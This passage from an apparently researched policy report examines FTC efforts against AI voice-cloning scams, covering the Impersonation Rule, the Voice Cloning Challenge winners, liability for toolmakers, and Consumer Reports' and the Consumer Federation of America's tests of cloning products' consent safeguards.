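These figures cover all impersonation scams, and the FTC does not publish a separate total for those that use AI. They also leave out victims who never report. EPIC's *Consumer Advocates Written Testimony Impersonation SNPRM Hearing (1/17/25)* (2025), which the privacy group submitted with six other organizations, cited a survey of 3,000 adults, reported by CNN, in which more than a quarter said that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year. People can't reliably tell a cloned voice from a good mimic or a bad telephone line, so the survey is better evidence of public worry than of how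 common the scams are. EPIC's account of a retired lecturer who lost £17,000 to a romance scammer using deepfakes is stronger evidence, but it is one case.

### The proposal on individuals and the rule in use

Nine organizations had places at the January 2025 hearing, including EPIC, the six that had requested it and the consumer group Truth in Advertising. Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* records that the group's earlier comment supported both the ban on impersonating individuals and liability for those who knowingly supply the means. The group's timeline of the proceeding lists nothing after the hearing. In June 2026 the FTC still described the rule as covering impersonation of government agencies and businesses, so the proposal on individuals appears to have stalled.

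As a result, the rule covers only some of the voice-cloning fraud that Atleson warned about. A scammer violates it by cloning a bank employee's voice to pose as the bank, but not by cloning the voice of the victim's daughter or using deepfake video to invent a romantic partner. The FTC can pursue the last two under Section 5, with the weaker remedies. The 2024 proposal expressly covered fictitious people, such as the invented partner.

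The FTC has used the rule regularly under both administrations. It brought five cases in the first year, including one against Superior Servicing, which allegedly pretended to be affiliated with the Department of Education and took millions of dollars from student loan borrowers with false promises of forgiveness. A federal court froze the company's assets in November 2024. By June 2026 the agency had brought a dozen actions and obtained over $70 million for consumers. Later defendants included American Tax Service, accused of posing as the IRS, and Accelerated Debt Settlement, accused of targeting older people with offers of debt relief. GALA, a lawyers' network, commented on the Accelerated Debt case that the current FTC seems willing to use a tool that originated under Khan.

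In its summaries, the FTC does not say that any of these defendants used AI to imitate anyone, though some may have. But the companies it names sold debt relief, health insurance or business opportunities under their own names, and had assets that a court could freeze. An anonymous caller abroad with a cloned voice is much harder to sue, which was the supporters' main argument for a supplier clause.

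## The Voice Cloning Challenge and the safeguards the post asked for

On 16 November 2023, while the FTC was finishing the Impersonation Rule, it announced the Voice Cloning Challenge, a contest with prize money for ways to protect people from cloned voices. It took entries from 2 to 12 January 2024. The FTC ran the contest under the America COMPETES Act, which lets federal agencies award prizes for new ideas. The contest imposed no liability and did not require any company to adopt a winning idea or change its products.

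The FTC had run four earlier contests against illegal robocalls, and some winners built lasting businesses, according to its *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), which summarized the Challenge for the telecommunications regulator. In its launch post, the FTC denied that the new contest was "a call for self-regulation". It added that if no viable ideas emerged, policymakers should treat that as an early warning and consider stricter limits on the technology.

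### How the judges chose

An entry had to address at least one of three tasks: limiting unauthorized people's use of cloning software (prevention or authentication), detecting a cloned voice during a call (real-time detection), or checking a recording, such as a voicemail, for cloning afterward (later evaluation).

FTC staff chose up to 20 finalists from one-page abstracts and optional videos. Three outside judges then read explanations of up to ten pages. The judges were Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, Britt Paris, an information scholar at Rutgers, and Beau Woods, who runs a security firm. Entries could still be at the concept stage, so a prize is only weak evidence that a technology works.

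The judges scored entries out of 100, with 50 points for feasibility and 30 for resilience to technological change. The main concern of Atleson's post, shifting responsibility to companies and reducing the burden on consumers, counted for only the remaining 20. Under feasibility, the judges also considered whether an idea could work in the current market or needed the cooperation of other businesses. This may have favored products that an outside firm could sell over changes that cloning companies would have to make themselves.

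### The four winners

The FTC named four winners on 8 April 2024. Three of them split $35,000 equally. The fourth, Pindrop Security, received only recognition, because FTC rules barred organizations with ten or more people from winning cash prizes.

AI Detect, from the Maryland company OmniSpeech, classifies speech as real or synthetic. Its chief executive, David Przygoda, said in Michigan Public's *The government announced winners of a contest* (2024) that the software learns from features such as inflection. He said cloned voices don't move easily between emotions, whereas a person can be amused in one sentence and distraught in the next. The detector could help the target of a scam call only if a phone or app maker built it in and ran it during the call.

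A cue like this is useful only until the generators improve. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) against the cloning company Speechify, the company's software read scam scripts in a "breathless, panicked voice". This suggests that emotional speech is becoming a less reliable test, although sustained panic is not the change of mood that Przygoda described.

Pindrop's system also detects clones. According to the FTC press release, it examines each incoming call or piece of audio in two-second chunks and flags the suspicious ones. It needs access to the audio, which a bank's call center has. On a call from a scammer to someone's grandmother, it could help only if her phone or telephone company ran it.

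False alarms are a serious problem for any detector used on ordinary calls. If one call in 10,000 used a cloned voice, a detector that caught every clone but wrongly flagged 1% of genuine calls would raise about 100 false alarms for each clone it caught, and people would soon ignore it. A bank can cope better because it can follow up a flag with a security question. The FTC gave no accuracy figures for either detector when it announced the prizes.

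DeFake, by Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, is designed to protect voice recordings from cloning by adding small distortions that people cannot hear but that mislead cloning software, so that the synthetic voice sounds like someone else. Consumers could use it through an app, but Zhang writes in the abstract, *DeFake*, that social media and streaming companies are better placed to apply it. It does not protect recordings already online without it, or speech that a scammer records by phoning the victim's relative.

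Zhang, who called DeFake "a first step", tested two techniques for removing the distortions and reported that filtering strong enough to break the protection also damaged the audio too much for cloning. But Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) later evaluated protective distortions of this kind systematically in *De-AntiFake* and found that attackers can neutralize much of their effect. Attackers can also keep a copy of a published recording and wait for better tools, while the protection on that recording stays the same.

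OriginStory, from a team including the Arizona State University researcher Visar Berisha, authenticates real speech instead of looking for fakes. Sensors measure signals from the speaker's throat and mouth while the microphone records the sound. If the two match, the device adds a watermark showing that a human produced the speech. The FTC said the design used sensors already present in many devices, but the trade publication RedTech later described an additional radar sensor beside the microphone and said phones would get the hardware only "eventually".

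Until most phones have such hardware, a missing watermark will mean very little, since a grandson calling on an old phone would lack one too. The watermark also confirms only that the speaker is human, so a good mimic would pass. OriginStory's watermark does have one advantage over labels on AI-generated audio, which is that a fraudster would have to forge it, whereas he can defeat a label by removing it.

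### Controls inside the product

None of the four winners is a control inside a cloning product. Atleson had asked sellers to build durable safeguards into their tools before release. One obvious example, a check that the person in the recording has consented, would have been eligible for the contest under prevention. The winning ideas would leave most of the work to banks, phone makers, social media companies and microphone manufacturers, and would not require the companies that sell voice cloning to change what they do. AI Detect's entry included a framework for greater public and private responsibility, but the FTC's summary gives no details of it.

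Two of the winners are detectors, and Atleson asked whether companies were relying too much on detection. Live detection partly answers his objection that the fraudster has often gone before anyone identifies a fake, because a warning during the call can reach the victim before they pay. But he also wrote that consumers should not have to work out whether they are hearing a fake, and a warning on a phone screen still leaves the decision to them.

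The FTC's conclusion that there was "no single solution" was fair. But the four remedies were partial, and all need other industries to adopt them. That result is arguably closer to the early warning described in the launch post than the agency's cheerful announcement suggested.

### "Assisting and facilitating"

On the day of the announcement, the FTC's Office of Technology published *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024), a staff post mostly about methods and their limits. For example, fraudsters may be able to remove or alter watermarks, and a bank that wrongly marks a cloned voice as authentic could do particular harm.

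Near the end, the staff wrote that a company could, in some situations, be liable for "assisting and facilitating" illegal activity if it released an AI tool that lends itself to abuse and had built no guardrails. Like Atleson's post, this was a staff opinion and created no duties.

"Assisting and facilitating" is language from the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which forbids giving substantial assistance to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking the rule's main provisions. Section 5 has no equivalent, and it is disputed whether means-and-instrumentalities liability reaches someone who merely helps. The staff probably had the telemarketing rule in mind, since they named it alongside Section 5 in the next paragraph, and the FTC had confirmed a month earlier that the rule covers AI-enabled scam calls.

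Even under the telemarketing rule, a lack of guardrails is not enough to make a toolmaker liable. The FTC would have to prove that a telemarketer broke the rule, and that the toolmaker gave substantial help and knew about the violation or deliberately avoided finding out. Deliberate avoidance is harder to prove than "reason to know," the standard in the supplier clause the FTC had proposed five weeks earlier.

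Missing guardrails could still serve as evidence that a company was avoiding knowledge of abuse, for example if it stopped monitoring after a run of complaints. Unfairness remains the better argument against a company that never built a consent check, and it doesn't depend on a telemarketing call. The FTC would need evidence that effective checks are available at a reasonable cost.

### Tests of cloning products in 2025 and 2026

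Some of that evidence comes from Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products. In March 2025 it published an assessment of voice cloning products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It chose products that were free or cheap and that varied in how they handled misuse. Its researchers then tried to clone an employee's voice with each one, using publicly available audio.

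Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that testers had easily cloned voices with four of the six products they tried. ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked users only to tick a box or otherwise state that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning harder by requiring the user to speak a specific phrase. Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required only a name, an email address or both to open an account, which would make a fraudster difficult to trace.

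The Consumer Reports test suggests that a consent check is practical, because two companies selling to the same kind of customer already had one. This would help the FTC in an unfairness case, since a company could not easily argue that asking for a spoken phrase would make its product unsellable. The test was small, and Consumer Reports picked the products deliberately, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of the market lacks a check. The test also did not measure how often criminals use these products.

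Consumer Reports recommended that companies confirm the speaker's consent, for instance by having them record a unique script, and collect credit card details so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a user. It also wanted companies to watermark their output, offer a tool that detects it, and block both clones of influential figures and phrases common in scams. These recommendations are much closer to the built-in features Atleson asked for than anything that won the Challenge. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* adds that products with minimal safeguards may already violate consumer protection law.

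ElevenLabs responded that it already had safeguards, including customer screening and a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, Biometric Update reported. Blocking famous voices helps against fake endorsements and election calls, but it doesn't protect the private individuals whose voices scammers copy to frighten their families.

Consumer Reports then took its findings to regulators. Its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) asked the FTC to finish the rule against impersonating individuals and to hold companies accountable when they "knowingly facilitate fraud". More than 75,000 people had signed the petition by the time the group delivered it, around August 2025. The delivery announcement, *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, asked the agency to use Section 5 against companies that "facilitate" voice-cloning scams, without the word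 "knowingly". The difference is important because most of the companies in the test had weak safeguards but no proven knowledge of a particular fraud.

Meanwhile, voice cloning was getting easier. Microsoft released a speech model that can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, according to Biometric Update's *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud*. Microsoft's policies require the speaker's consent, but the article called enforcement an open question.

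The closest thing to a retest is the complaint against Speechify that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sent to the FTC and state attorneys general on 27 July 2026. The UCLA law students who prepared it opened free and paid accounts, cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, and entered scripts based on known scams, including a fake tax demand and a grandchild's plea for bail money. They reported that the product read the scripts aloud without a warning or restriction. They also had a clone of Joe Biden's voice repeat the message of a 2024 robocall that had told New Hampshire voters to stay home.

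Speechify seems to have changed its product since the Consumer Reports test. It now asks users to read a script as well as tick a box, which resembles what Consumer Reports had recommended. The Consumer Federation of America alleges that the company does not verify the result, so the script only appears to check consent. The federation is seeking enforcement, and no regulator or court has endorsed its claims. If the claims are accurate, a survey that only counted which companies display a consent prompt would overstate the protection.

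The complaint calls the script deceptive because users would believe that it prevents unauthorized cloning. But the people most at risk never see the script, and the FTC would have to show that it affects the decisions of those who do. The unfairness claim is stronger, since the complaint describes better verification as affordable and the victims cannot protect themselves.

The complaint also argues that Speechify has known about the weakness since Consumer Reports sent it questions, which it did not answer. Under the standard Ferguson set out in the Rytr case, such general knowledge would probably not make Speechify liable for supplying the means of deception, but it would weaken any argument that the harm was unforeseeable.
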